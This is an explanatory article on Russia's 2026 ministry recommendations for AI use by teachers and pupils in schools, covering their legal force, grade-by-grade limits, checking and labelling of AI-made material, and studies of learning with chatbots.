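# Russia's 2026 recommendations on the use of AI in schools

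## What the ministry sent to schools and what legal force it has

In September 2026 Russia's Ministry of Education sent the country's regions a document on how schoolteachers may use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work and how far they may let pupils use it. It covers lesson preparation, pupils' use of AI at different ages, personal data and the choice of AI service. Teachers now have a federal text to consult if they write tests with a chatbot or suspect that one wrote a pupil's essay. Russian officials call this type of document methodological recommendations, which give advice on practice but create no legal duties by themselves. Much of the press coverage has obscured how far the document binds teachers.

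The Ministry of Education (Minprosveshcheniya), headed by Sergei Kravtsov, is responsible for schools, while universities have a separate ministry. Another federal body, Rosobrnadzor (Рособрнадзор), supervises education and oversees the state examinations, which pupils take at the end of grades 9 and 11. Russian schooling has three levels: primary (grades 1–4), basic (5–9) and upper secondary (10–11). For each level, the ministry issues a binding state educational standard, known by its Russian initials as FGOS, which sets out what schools must teach and pupils must achieve. Formal assessment is called attestation. Intermediate attestation is the school's own testing during schooling, and final attestation is the state examinations.

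Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request by predicting what is likely to follow, based on the request and its training data. Because a likely answer isn't always true, the software can produce fluent but false statements, and someone has to check its output before a class relies on it.

### How the document became public

The press reported the contents of the recommendations before the ministry announced them. By 12 September the state news agency TASS had published an account by Olga Khlytina, who directs the institute of history, humanities and social education at Novosibirsk's pedagogical university. Третьяк (2026) retold it that day in *ИИ в школе* ("AI in school") for a regional news site. Khlytina described limits by grade, a ban on AI in attestation, and suggested uses for every school subject. A literature teacher, for example, might use an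 AI service to draw portraits of characters, or to read passages aloud so that pupils can practise expressive reading.

*Минпросвещения направило школам рекомендации по использованию ИИ*, a news item from the radio station Говорит Москва that was online by 14 September, reported that the ministry had sent the recommendations to schools. A day later, *ИИ в школе* (2026), in the national teachers' newspaper Учительская газета, reported that the ministry had sent them to the regions. The two versions are compatible, since federal letters commonly reach schools through regional education departments. The newspaper also gave what appears to be the document's full title, "Methodological recommendations for the teaching staff of general-education organisations on applying artificial intelligence in their professional activity". The title makes teachers the addressees, so where the document deals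 with pupils, it is advising teachers on what to allow them.

By 21 September, Александров (2026) reported in *Минпросвещения разъяснило правила использования ИИ в школах* that the ministry had "clarified" the rules, under which pupils may study with neural networks but may not pass off the results as their own work. The ministry's main publicity came only on 26 September, when its press service issued statements to the state agencies. РИА Новости's *В Минпросвещения рассказали о применении ИИ учителями в школе* (2026) carried one of these, a list of uses open to teachers. The government's official newspaper printed a summary with a comment by Kravtsov in Российская газета's *Критическое мышление, безопасность, ответственность* (2026). The teachers' newspaper returned to the subject two days later in Учительская газета's *В Минпросвещения России рассказали о правилах использования ИИ в школе*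 (2026). The contents match and everything points to a single document, though someone who saw the news only at the end of the month could easily have taken it for a second one.

The full text of the recommendations does not seem to be publicly available. The ministry's website has a page titled *Минпросвещения России определило правила использования ИИ в школе* ("Russia's Ministry of Education has set the rules for using AI in school"). The fullest press account, Antipov's (2026) *Нейросети заходят в российские школы по новым правилам*, links to that page. Neither Antipov nor the other journalists give the number or date of the covering letter, or the names of the people who wrote the recommendations. Outsiders therefore know the document through the ministry's summary and press accounts. Because many of these accounts are in state-owned media and repeat one press-service statement, their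 agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Khlytina's account is better evidence because she spoke two weeks before the press service did, and the two versions agree on the middle and upper grades and on attestation. She said the criteria by which teachers must judge AI-made materials include scientific correctness, the state standard, the age of the pupils and conformity with Russia's "spiritual and moral values". Российская газета and Antipov leave out the last of these. The published summaries are probably incomplete in other places too.

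### Why the headlines speak of bans

Several outlets reported the document as if it were a new law. On 12 September, Говорит Москва published *Минпросвещения запретило младшеклассникам пользоваться ИИ* ("The Ministry of Education has banned the youngest pupils from using AI"). On 26 September, Life.ru's *Минпросвещения РФ определило правила использования ИИ учениками* (2026) opened with a ban on AI in attestation, then said in the next sentence that these "new rules" came from methodological recommendations. Life.ru's *Без нейросетей до пятого класса* (2026), published two weeks earlier, also had "rules" in its headline but was more careful in its opening, which reported that the ministry *recommends* that pupils in grades 1–4 not use AI services on their own.

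The ministry is partly responsible, because it announced that it had "set the rules". The document's wording probably contributed too. Many of its points seem to be written as flat prohibitions, so an editor can quote "may not" correctly in a headline and still overlook that the document is a set of recommendations. Kravtsov used milder language in his comment printed in Российская газета, where he spoke of teachers needing *ориентиры* (points of orientation).

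The accounts also differ on details. Третьяк writes that primary pupils may not use AI services at all, but according to the summary in Российская газета, they may use them with a teacher's help. The same summary says teachers are forbidden to upload pupils' marks and personal details, while Куницына (2026) wrote in *Минпросвещения дало рекомендации об использовании в школах нейросетей*, on the state broadcaster's site, that the ministry does "not advise" it. Without the text of the recommendations, one cannot tell which wording the ministry used.

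A ministry document's legal force depends more on its form than on the verb it uses. To impose duties on citizens, a Russian ministry has to issue a normative act, normally an order (*приказ*), register it with the Ministry of Justice and publish it officially. Government rules dating from 1997 do not allow such acts to be issued as letters. None of the September accounts mentions an order or a registration for the AI recommendations.

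The ninth-grade interview in Russian is an example of how recommendations can supplement an order. In a letter of 25 November 2025, Рособрнадзор (2025) sent out recommendations on the interview "for use in work". The letter cites the grade 9 examination procedure, an order of 4 April 2023 that the Ministry of Justice registered on 12 May of that year. The order requires schools to hold the interview, and the recommendations help them hold it properly. A school that followed the order but not the recommendations would have broken no law.

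Parliament restricted the use of mobile phones in lessons by amending the education law in December 2023. The AI recommendations have no such legal basis of their own, though in several places they repeat requirements in other laws.

### Which parts already bind schools

| Point in the recommendations | Binding source behind it | What remains advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the state examinations | The examination procedures, which are registered orders and bar phones and other communication devices | Very little |
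| No AI in intermediate attestation | The school's own assessment rules, if they exclude AI | The exclusion itself, until the school adopts it |
| No personal data of pupils, parents or staff in AI services without a legal basis | Federal Law 152-FZ on personal data | The wider list of materials to keep out, where no other confidentiality rule covers them |
| Lesson materials must fit the standard and the programme | The state educational standard and the teacher's duty to teach the approved programme | The particular checks for AI-made material |
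| Limits on pupils' use by grade | None named in the press accounts | The whole scheme |
| Priority for Russian AI models | None yet in early September, when, according to Antipov, the government was considering such a preference | The whole preference |

Journalists have usually reported the first two rows as one ban, but the rules have different legal bases. In the state examinations, a federal order already prohibits pupils from having a phone, so the organisers can remove a pupil who uses one to consult a chatbot. For intermediate attestation, the education law leaves the form and procedure to each school. AI is therefore legally excluded from a year-end test in grade 7 only if the school's own rules or the conditions of the test exclude it. The ministry can recommend that schools do this, but the recommendation does not itself prohibit AI.

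### How a school can turn the advice into rules

Schools get their power to make rules from the Federal Law "On Education in the Russian Federation", No. 273-FZ of 2012. Article 28 authorizes schools to draw up rules of conduct for pupils and work rules for staff. Under Article 30, a school adopts what the law calls local normative acts, written rules that apply to the people who study and work there. The subjects listed in the article include the forms, frequency and procedure of testing during the year and of intermediate attestation. A school that wants to make the ministry's limits binding could therefore amend its assessment regulations or adopt separate regulations on AI.

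Before adopting an act that affects pupils' or employees' rights, the school must also, under Article 30, take account of the views of the pupils' and parents' councils and, where labour law requires it, of staff representatives. If a provision leaves pupils or staff worse off than they would be under the legislation, it does not apply and the school must repeal it. For example, a headteacher could not use an internal act to waive the parental consent that personal data law requires. Under the Labour Code, the school must also have teachers sign to confirm that they have read any internal act that directly concerns their work, so forwarding a ministry document to the staff chat is not enough.

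Once the act is in place, a school can discipline pupils for breaking it. Article 43 requires pupils to observe the school's internal rules and allows the school to respond to a breach with a remark, a reprimand or, in serious cases and under further conditions, expulsion. The same article exempts primary school pupils from all disciplinary measures. A school therefore cannot discipline pupils for breaking the "ban" for grades 1–4, which produced the biggest headlines, even if its own rules include it. The limit can only work through the teachers who plan lessons and the parents at home, over whom the school has little authority under its internal rules.

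A teacher can set an essay to be written without AI even if the school has no internal act on the matter, because this clearly falls within the freedom Article 47 gives teachers to choose sound methods and means of teaching. By all accounts, the recommendations also let teachers restrict AI in tasks meant to exercise a pupil's own analysis, argument or creativity. An internal act becomes important when a dispute goes beyond the classroom. A parent who challenges a mark may ask which rule the pupil broke, and citing the ministry's advice is a weak reply if the school never adopted it and the teacher never told pupils that AI was not allowed.

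In practice the document will influence schools more than its form implies. Most schools answer to a municipal or regional education department, and a headteacher who ignores a federal recommendation may have to explain why. The document may also serve as a standard of ordinary professional care when something goes wrong, and Kravtsov has assigned responsibility in such cases to the teacher. But neither pressure from education departments nor evidence of good practice amounts to a legal duty, so a teacher facing a reprimand would be right to ask for the order or internal act on which it is based.

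### Documents easily confused with it

The ministry and its institutes have also published papers with similar names on teaching *about* AI. *Методические рекомендации по изучению основ искусственного интеллекта в учебном предмете «Информатика»* (Самылкина and Салахова, 2025) covers how to teach the basics of AI in grades 5–9, both in informatics, the Russian school subject for computing, and in extracurricular classes. It is also a set of methodological recommendations, and it drew publicity in the summer of 2026. It deals with the content of one subject, while the September document is for teachers of every subject, including those who don't teach about AI.

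The updated state standard for upper secondary school, which Antipov cites as a sign that AI is entering the school programme itself, is a binding act. Schools must teach whatever it requires pupils in grades 10–11 to learn about AI. The September recommendations, which became public in the same year, do not have that force. A school may decline to let its pupils use chatbots for homework, but it may not drop material that the standard prescribes.

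Two smaller developments add to the confusion. In February 2026 the AI Alliance (2026), an industry association, announced that the ministry had added its AI textbook for grades 5–9 to the federal list of textbooks, for use from September. The ministry did this through Order No. 973, whereas the September document was not issued as an order. Life.ru has also reported plans for a course called "Artificial Intelligence and Information Security", to start in the second quarter of the 2026/27 school year. The course is extracurricular, not a new compulsory subject.

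### What regions and schools have done since

*В младших классах новосибирских школ запретили использовать ИИ* (Новосибирские новости, 2026) relies on Khlytina's account of the federal document. It is the only September report that looks like news of a regional decision, because its headline means that Novosibirsk's schools have banned AI in the junior grades. The article cites no act of the region, the city or any school, and its only local connection appears to be that Khlytina works in Novosibirsk.

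The other accounts name no region or school that had adopted its own rules by the end of September. The document had been out for only about two weeks by then, and a school that consults its councils needs longer, so this is weak evidence about what has happened since. At the federal level, Antipov reports that 250,000 teachers are to complete a training programme on working with AI by the end of 2026. Parents and teachers can most reliably find out whether a particular school has made the ministry's advice a rule by checking its website, where Article 29 of the education law obliges it to publish its internal rules, including those on assessment.

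## A teacher prepares a lesson with AI

The recommendations give teachers the most freedom when they prepare lessons. According to the press-service statement in РИА Новости, teachers may use AI services to create and adapt notes, tasks, tests, presentations, images, diagrams, charts and videos, and to find, organise and analyse sources. The grade limits don't apply to this work, because the teacher operates the software and the pupils see only the result. Antipov reports that even primary teachers, whose pupils may not use AI on their own, may use it to plan lessons.

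In return, the ministry expects teachers to check what the software produces and to be open about using it. Whether AI is worth using then depends largely on how long the checking takes. There is some evidence on this, but the only controlled measurement comes from England.

### What teachers may ask for

Much of the press-service statement is about adapting material. A teacher can use AI to turn one text into an easier and a harder version, or to fit it to particular pupils, including children with disabilities. A teacher with a full class seldom has time to write several versions of every task by hand.

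Many children with disabilities follow an adapted programme, which the school draws up on the advice of a commission of doctors, psychologists and teachers. A chatbot told only to simplify a text has no information about that programme, so it may cut a concept the child still has to learn or keep a type of task the child can't do. The teacher therefore has to check the simplified version against the child's programme as well as the original text.

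Teachers may also use AI for some paperwork. РИА Новости lists electronic registers and pupils' diaries, reports, plans and monitoring, and an earlier account by Говорит Москва adds teachers' reviews of lessons they have taught. The ministry also allows the use of AI to analyse pupils' results, which raises separate questions about personal data.

Teachers may also use AI to analyse the behaviour of "participants in educational relations" (which in Russian education law covers pupils, parents and teachers), to model how a conflict might develop, and to prepare advice on preventing or resolving it. For example, a teacher about to meet a father who is angry about his daughter's mark could describe the dispute to the AI without names, ask for the objections he is likely to raise, and rehearse her answers.

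This seems harmless as a rehearsal. Analysing how a real child behaves is riskier, because the software has only the teacher's side and can turn it into a confident account of the child's motives. The published checks on AI material cover facts, the programme, method and age. They are of little help here, because a teacher can't look up why two pupils fell out the way they could look up a date.

### Using AI in front of the class

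The ministry also lets teachers use AI output in lessons. Российская газета gives the example of asking pupils to find the mistake in a neural network's answer. Antipov describes further steps, in which the class tests the answer's arguments and then justifies the correct solution itself. The last step matters most, because pupils may guess which date is wrong but have to go back to the source to defend the right one.

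The exercise works best when the teacher already knows where the mistake is. An answer generated live may contain no mistake, or one that nobody notices, so picking a flawed answer beforehand is safer.

One of the subject-specific suggestions Khlytina described was to generate portraits of literary characters. These portraits can serve the same purpose as a flawed answer. In *A Hero of Our Time*, Lermontov draws attention to the contrast between Pechorin's fair hair and his black moustache and eyebrows, but an image generator could easily make them all dark. Pupils who compare the picture with the chapter will read the description more closely. If the teacher only shows the portrait on a slide, it could fix the wrong face in their minds.

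### What the teacher has to check

The accounts agree that a teacher must check all AI-made material before using it, but they list different checks.

| Check | Who lists it | What the teacher needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Российская газета, Antipov, Khlytina | Whether every statement is true, including those in the answer key |
| State standard and programme | Российская газета, Antipov, Khlytina | Whether this class is supposed to learn this, and in this year |
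| Teaching method | Antipov | Whether the task exercises the skill it is meant to exercise |
| Age | Российская газета, Antipov, Khlytina | Whether pupils of this age can read and cope with it |
| "Spiritual and moral values" | Khlytina | Whether the material accords with them; the accounts describe no test |

Новосибирские новости quotes Khlytina's phrase "scientific correctness", which suggests checking a text's explanations as well as its facts. A text can have all its dates right and still explain an event in a way that historians abandoned long ago.

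The values requirement appears only in Tretyak's paraphrase of Khlytina's comments, not in the ministry's summary. Khlytina may have taken it from the full text, or added it herself as something any Russian teacher trainer would take for granted.

The answer makes limited practical difference, because teachers already have to work within these values. A presidential decree of November 2022 lists "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including patriotism, mercy, justice and historical memory, and the state standard for grades 5–9 refers to such values where it describes what schooling should achieve. A teacher who checks a worksheet against the standard therefore already has to consider them.

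This check is much harder to apply than the others. Suppose a chatbot proposes the question "Were Peter the Great's reforms worth their human cost?" Two conscientious teachers could disagree about whether it encourages justice and mercy or undermines patriotism, and each could cite the decree's list in support. A cautious teacher may drop the question, even though questions like it make pupils argue.

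### Labels and authorship

Российская газета reports that teachers should mark AI material "Created with the help of AI" and should not present AI text as their own unless they disclose the AI's part and rework the text themselves. Antipov describes a narrower rule, under which teachers may not pass off generated text as their own work in competitions, publications or assessment materials unless they have reworked it. He adds that "in such cases" they should disclose the use of AI and name the technology.

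Russian teachers can apply to be assessed for a first or highest qualification category, which usually brings higher pay. They support the application with evidence of their work, which can include published lesson plans and success in professional contests. A teacher who submits an AI-generated lesson plan as her own may therefore earn more, which helps explain why the ministry singled out these situations.

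The two versions leave it unclear whether an ordinary worksheet needs a label. The newspaper's summary requires one, while Antipov's paraphrase seems to require one only for work that a teacher presents as her own. Labelling everything takes a few seconds and satisfies both readings. A colleague who inherits the file will also know that AI wrote the first draft, which is useful if an error turns up later.

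It is also unclear how much of the text a teacher must change before it becomes hers. Neither account gives a measure, though replacing a few words would hardly count. For a competition entry, the safest course is to keep the AI's draft so that she can show what she added.

According to the newspaper, teachers should also tell parents that they use AI, for instance at a parents' meeting, and explain the rules and risks to pupils.

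### A history worksheet from request to classroom

A teacher might want a worksheet for grade 8, where the history course covers Russia in the eighteenth century. Her topic is the Table of Ranks, Peter the Great's 1722 decree, which sorted military, civil and court posts into fourteen classes and tied a man's status to his service. Some of her pupils read slowly, and others finish early and get bored.

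She gives the AI service the grade, the topic and the textbook paragraph that the class has just read. She asks for two versions of eight questions each, with an answer key. The basic version should open with a short text, explain terms such as "hereditary nobility", and ask questions that pupils can answer from the text. The advanced version should cover the same facts and end with a question that calls for an argument. She doesn't mention any pupil, because the service needs only the two levels. She plans to copy an extract from Peter's decree out of a published edition, because a chatbot can invent convincing eighteenth-century wording.

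The draft arrives within a minute and reads well. The basic text includes the sentence "Anyone who reached the fourteenth class, the lowest, became a hereditary noble." Both versions then include a question about a clerk's son who has just received the lowest civil rank. According to the answer key, his children will be born noble.

The answer is wrong. Under the decree, the lowest officer's rank brought hereditary nobility in the army, but a civil servant had to reach the eighth class to get it. The software applied the military rule to everyone. A teacher who half remembers the topic could easily miss the error, because the sentence is true of army officers.

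The fact check catches this error if the teacher compares the sentence with the textbook or the decree, rather than just judging whether it sounds right. The other checks would miss it, because the Table of Ranks belongs to the grade 8 programme, applying a rule to an invented case is sound teaching, and fourteen-year-olds can follow the language. Asking the same chatbot to check its work might help, but that isn't an independent check, and the teacher would still need the textbook to know which answer to believe.

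The programme check catches other faults. If the draft had included a question on how nineteenth-century tsars made it harder to earn nobility, the question could have been accurate but would still have belonged in grade 9.

The teacher corrects the sentence and then has to find the same mistake wherever else it appears, because the worksheets at two levels repeat the same facts. She must also change the answer key for both versions. She adds the extract from the decree to the advanced sheet, rewrites the final question so that pupils have to use the extract, and puts "Created with the help of AI" at the foot of the page.

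She can still use the original sentence. At the start of the lesson she puts it on the board, tells the class that an AI service wrote it, and asks for whom it is true and for whom it is false. To answer, the pupils have to distinguish the army from the civil service, which was the main difficulty of the topic. If she had missed the error, thirty pupils would have learned something false, and under the recommendations she would have been responsible.

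### How much time AI saves

The most useful measurement comes from a randomised trial of ChatGPT in lesson preparation, published in December 2024 by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools. The trial involved 259 teachers who taught science to pupils aged 11 to 13 at 68 secondary schools. About half received a guide to using ChatGPT and prepared lessons with it, while the others worked without generative AI.

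The ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, 31% less than the comparison group's 81.5 minutes. An independent panel reviewed a sample of the teaching materials and found no noticeable difference in quality between the two groups.

The trial covered one subject and two year groups, and the teachers reported their own time, knowing which trial group they were in. It did not measure whether pupils learned more. The chatbots available in 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026. Better software should need fewer corrections, but a teacher who finds no errors in twenty worksheets may stop checking them carefully.

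Later figures are much larger and less reliable. In a Gallup survey published in June 2025, American teachers who used AI every week estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, about fourteen times the English result. Google reported an average saving of ten hours a week from a pilot with about a hundred teachers in Northern Ireland. These figures cover more kinds of work, including letters and administration, which explains part of the gap. But they are also the teachers' own estimates, without a comparison group, and it is hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

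There is even less evidence from Russia. In Агранович's *Российские учителя проходят курсы по работе с ИИ* (2026), Nadezhda Drugova, a chemistry teacher from the Moscow region, says that generating personalised tasks on atomic structure or organic chemistry saves her hours of preparation, and that her pupils find the tasks more varied and interesting. She had just completed the ministry's AI course, and the article quotes only graduates who liked it. When the ministry announced the course, Kravtsov claimed that well-designed AI scenarios raise pupils' engagement and deepen their understanding of the material. *Российских учителей бесплатно обучат использовать ИИ* (Открытые системы, 2026) quotes him but cites no study to support the claim.

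*ИИ-грамотность детей и взрослых*, a set of slides by Надежда Лихошерст, lists the idea that AI will reduce teachers' working time as a myth, along with the ideas that AI will replace teachers and that it gives stupid answers. Лихошерст is a methodologist at the education company of Sber, Russia's largest bank and a developer of AI models. The slides offer no data, but this is an unusual claim for a vendor's trainer to make to teachers.

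### Whether checking uses up the saving

The English trial measured the whole job of preparing a lesson, so the 56.2 minutes include whatever checking and editing the teachers did. Those using AI still finished sooner, which counts against sceptical teachers' objection that a worksheet they have to verify line by line saves them no time at all.

But they may have checked less than the Russian ministry asks. The time saved in the trial leaves room for some additional checking. A teacher who saves 25 minutes a week and uses AI for five pieces of material could spend about five more minutes checking each one before the saving disappears. That is enough to compare a page of questions with a textbook paragraph she knows well, but probably too little to check a long text on an unfamiliar topic, where she has to find the sources first.

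The time she saves therefore depends on what she asks for. If she gives the software her own text and requests an easier version, she already knows the facts and only has to check that they are still correct. A new text full of names and dates takes much longer to verify. Beginners and people teaching outside their own subject also need more time to check than experienced teachers, who spot errors quickly. They have the most to gain from a ready-made lesson and may be the most tempted to use it unread.

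The label and the notice to parents take very little time. If the recommendations make AI unattractive to teachers, it will be because of the fact check, which a careful teacher would do even without a ministry document.

### How many Russian teachers use AI

About 40% of Russian teachers regularly use AI tools in their work, according to the newspaper Известия. Агентство «Москва» repeated the figure in August 2026 in *Минпросвещения: 250 тыс. российских учителей обучат работе с ИИ до конца года*, but its report does not give the sample size or define "regularly". In the OECD's 2024 international survey, an average of 36% of teachers had used AI in their work during the previous year. The Russian figure is plausible, but it does not show how many of these teachers use AI to prepare lessons and how many use it for other work, such as writing letters to parents.

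If the estimate is roughly right, several hundred thousand teachers were already using AI before the ministry told them how to check and label the results.

### Training 250,000 teachers

The ministry is addressing the problem of checking mainly through a free training course called "Artificial Intelligence in the Teacher's Work". It runs the course with the ministry for digital development and the State University of Education, and planned for 250,000 teachers, almost a quarter of the country's total, to complete it by the end of 2026. The Moskva news agency reports that the course is open to complete beginners and confident users. Teachers first learn how language models work, then prepare lessons, presentations and tasks of varying difficulty.

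The practical part differs by subject. Mathematics teachers learn to make animations that show how a formula or theorem works, biology and geography teachers learn to illustrate natural processes, and language teachers learn to build interactive exercises from audio and video. Sergei Gerashchenko, who directs one of the university's institutes, told Агранович that teachers also learn where neural networks often go wrong, so that they check generated content rather than trust it blindly. Natalya Dibrova, a literature teacher from Armavir, said she had learned to adapt materials for children with different educational needs and now uses some of the course's topics in her media literacy lessons.

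The first intake began on 25 September 2026, about two weeks after the recommendations became public, and the third finished on 26 November, according to Говорит Москва's *В Минцифры рассказали о запуске на «Госуслугах» курса по ИИ для учителей* (2026). Each intake lasted between three and five weeks and ended with a test. That is long enough to learn to write a good request, but the published accounts mention no attempt to measure whether the course makes teachers better at noticing a false sentence about the Table of Ranks.

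On 7 December Kravtsov told a meeting of regional education officials that more than 252,000 teachers had completed AI courses, according to РИА Новости's *Кравцов назвал число педагогов, прошедших курсы по ИИ* (2026). That total would meet the ministry's target three weeks early, but in Агентство «Москва»'s *Более 250 тыс. российских педагогов прошли обучение работе с ИИ с начала года* (2026), the ministry's press service counts it from January, more than eight months before the new course began. Kravtsov also named different partners: the digital ministry, Sber and the internet company Yandex. He did not mention the State University of Education.

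The total may therefore include people who took other courses. The Ministry of Digitalization of Tatarstan's *IT teachers from Tatarstan start training under the AI programme* (2026), for example, describes a regional programme that began training all 623 of Tatarstan's IT teachers in May. It covers Sber's GigaChat among other tools. Neither report of the 252,000 shows whether the ministry counted regional courses like this one, or how many teachers took the federal course and passed its test. Anyone who completed a course before September did so without the recommendations, and may have learned to generate a worksheet but not what the ministry now expects a teacher to check in it.

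## When pupils of different ages may use AI

The recommendations are much stricter about pupils using AI than about teachers using it, because the software may do a pupil's exercise for him. When a teacher drafts a worksheet with AI, the pupils still have to do the exercise themselves. The recommendations set different limits for three age groups and let the teacher rule out AI for certain tasks.

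### The three age groups

The age groups match the three levels of Russian schooling. The most precise wording for grades 5–11 is in a press-service statement that РИА Новости quoted in *В Минпросвещения рассказали, как школьники смогут использовать ИИ* (2026).

| Grades | Approximate age | What pupils may do with AI | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7–10 | Nothing on their own | The teacher's help, according to Российская газета |
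| 5–9 | 11–15 | Search for information and do a first sorting of it, get additional explanations of difficult concepts, visualise material, build quick models, test hypotheses | The teacher's permission |
| 10–11 | 16–17 | All of the above, plus project and research work, such as analysing large data sets, building predictive models, automating calculations and making visuals to present results | The teacher's permission |

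Shorter summaries omit two important words, "first" and "additional". The press service wrote of a *first* sorting of information, so a pupil who has the software group twenty search results still has to evaluate them himself. It also wrote of *additional* explanations, which supplement the teacher's and the textbook's.

РИА Новости reports that all pupils in grades 5–11, including the oldest, need the teacher's consent to use AI. Life.ru also reports that the teacher decides whether pupils may use AI in a particular task.

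The boundary between the two older groups is unclear. Pupils in grades 5–9 also do projects, although the ministry mentions project work only for grades 10–11. A grade 8 pupil with a project on river pollution can presumably use AI to look things up, explain ideas and draw a diagram, because her teacher may allow these uses in any learning task. A grade 9 pupil who fits a line to ten measurements has arguably built both a "quick model", which his teacher may allow, and a "predictive model", which is allowed only from grade 10. In practice, teachers will have to decide such cases.

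### Whether primary pupils may use AI at all

On 12 September, Tretyak, Говорит Москва and Татар-информ's *Минпросвещения РФ: ученики 1-4-х классов не должны использовать ИИ в школах* (2026) all reported a complete ban for grades 1–4. Two days later, Говорит Москва reported only that these pupils must not use neural networks independently. Куницына, who relied on what the press service told TASS, also wrote that they must not work with AI on their own.

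The narrower version is probably right, since it comes from the ministry and the broader one from early press reports. It still leaves unclear who may type. Российская газета reports that AI may be used "only with the teacher's help", which could mean that the teacher types while the class watches, or that a child types while the teacher sits beside him. A cautious school would let only the teacher type.

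### When a teacher may rule AI out

The teacher's power to bar AI from tasks that train analysis, argument or creative thinking covers homework as well as lessons, according to Tretyak.

According to РИА Новости, the teacher may use this power if the neural network could interfere with the learning goal. Antipov instead justifies the power by saying that AI can prevent the teacher from checking what the pupil did himself.

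If a teacher asks a class to think of arguments for a debate and won't mark them, she can bar AI under РИА Новости's version, because finding the arguments is the exercise. She has less reason to do so under Antipov's version, because there is nothing to check. РИА Новости was quoting the ministry, and its version also makes more sense in a document about teaching.

A teacher can allow AI for only part of a task. Irina Dvoretskaya, who studies digital technology in schools at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, shows how to do this with an essay in her slides for teachers, *Взаимодействие с инструментами генеративного ИИ в школе*. The pupil works out a plan with AI, picks the key ideas and arranges them in a diagram, and then writes the essay alone. Her example of the lowest level of AI use is a pupil who has GigaChat write the essay and submits it unchanged.

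Dvoretskaya disagrees with the ministry about AI searches, which it lets teachers allow from grade 5. She says AI helps with explaining and summarising but damages pupils' ability to search for, check and analyse information. Her list suggests that teachers should refuse AI searches in lessons meant to teach pupils how to find and compare sources.

AI explanations can also be wrong because the question contains a mistake. The slides give the example of asking why silver dissolves in hydrochloric acid. Silver doesn't, but the AI's answer assumes it does and describes a made-up reaction. A pupil who asks for help because he has misunderstood something is quite likely to include the misunderstanding in his question.

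### One topic in grades 3, 7 and 10

Photosynthesis comes up at all three levels of school, so it shows what changes with age.

In a grade 3 lesson on what plants need to live, a child asks why the bean on the dark shelf has gone pale. The teacher can ask an AI service for an explanation suited to eight-year-olds, check it, and read it to the class. She can also show an AI-generated picture, provided she checks it first, because it may well show the plant taking its food from the soil. The children don't use the AI service themselves. They put a second bean on the windowsill and compare the two a week later.

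By grade 7, pupils have studied photosynthesis in biology, and their teacher might ask whether pondweed gives off more oxygen in brighter light. With her permission, a pupil may ask a chatbot to explain chlorophyll again in simpler words, look up how other people have measured the effect, and get a diagram of the apparatus. If he also asks what to expect, the chatbot will answer that more light means more bubbles, up to a point. He may mistake this answer for a test of his hypothesis, which requires him to move the lamp and count the bubbles. The teacher can bar him from using AI to write the paragraph explaining his results, because writing it teaches him to analyse them.

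In grade 10 the course returns to photosynthesis at the level of the cell. A pupil doing a research project leaves an oxygen sensor in the tank for a week and collects thousands of readings. She may use AI to clean the data, calculate the rates, draw the graphs and build a model that predicts the rate at other light levels.

If she took all her readings in dim light, the model may predict that doubling the light will always double the oxygen. Even if the calculation is correct, that prediction is wrong, because the rate of oxygen production levels off once something else, such as carbon dioxide, is in short supply. Her teacher can check whether she understands this by asking what would happen under a much stronger lamp, and why.

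### Experiments on learning with AI

The best-known experiment with school pupils took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025). Nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9–11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a test on the same material without computers or notes.

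The groups differed only in the practice stage. One group had only its books and notes. Another had a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had a tutor built on the same model but instructed to give hints and hold back the answer. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Test score after losing access, compared with no AI |
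|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many pupils with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer. They practised less mathematics than their scores suggested, and they didn't realise they had learned less. The tutor's safeguards removed the harm, but pupils who used the tutor did no better in the test than pupils who had worked from books.

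GPT-4 alone solved only about half of these problems correctly. Current models would rarely get school mathematics wrong, so repeating the experiment with them would probably produce even higher practice scores with the plain chatbot. Pupils' scores might well show the same drop afterwards, because pupils can copy correct answers as easily as wrong ones.

An experiment in England had a similar result in a different subject. Kreijkes and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, had 405 pupils aged 14–15 study two texts by using an AI chatbot, taking notes, or doing both, depending on the group. Three days later, pupils remembered and understood more of a text if they had taken notes, with or without the chatbot, than if they had used the chatbot alone. Most had preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful.

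Other trials, in which an adult was closely involved, found gains. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper by De Simone and colleagues (2025), tested an after-school English programme in Nigeria. Pupils in the first year of upper secondary school used Microsoft's Copilot, also based on GPT-4, for six weeks while teachers guided the sessions. Their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations more than the comparison group's, a substantial effect for six weeks. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional hours of English.

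*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a paper by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a British trial of AI tutoring with 165 secondary pupils learning mathematics online. Human tutors checked every message that Google's model drafted and sent about three-quarters of them with little or no change. Pupils who got this supervised help solved 66% of first problems on the next topic, while those helped by human tutors without AI solved 61%. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, and the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

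Reviews that pool many studies usually report large benefits. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) combined 69 experimental studies and found that students who used ChatGPT performed better. But most participants were university students, and Deng and colleagues urged caution because of weaknesses in the tests given afterwards. If students can still use the chatbot during the final task, the result resembles the Turkish practice scores, which rose even where learning fell.

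There is much less evidence on younger children. In a study by Xu and colleagues (2022), either a person or a voice assistant read a story to 117 children aged three to six. Children understood the story better when the reader stopped to ask them questions, and the voice assistant's questions worked about as well as the person's. But this assistant followed a script, so it couldn't invent facts or do a child's homework.

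In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested an AI that suggested questions and hints to online tutors. The tutors worked with about 1,800 American schoolchildren, whose chance of mastering a topic rose by four percentage points. The Russian rule leaves this kind of arrangement open to grades 1–4, since the children don't operate the AI themselves.

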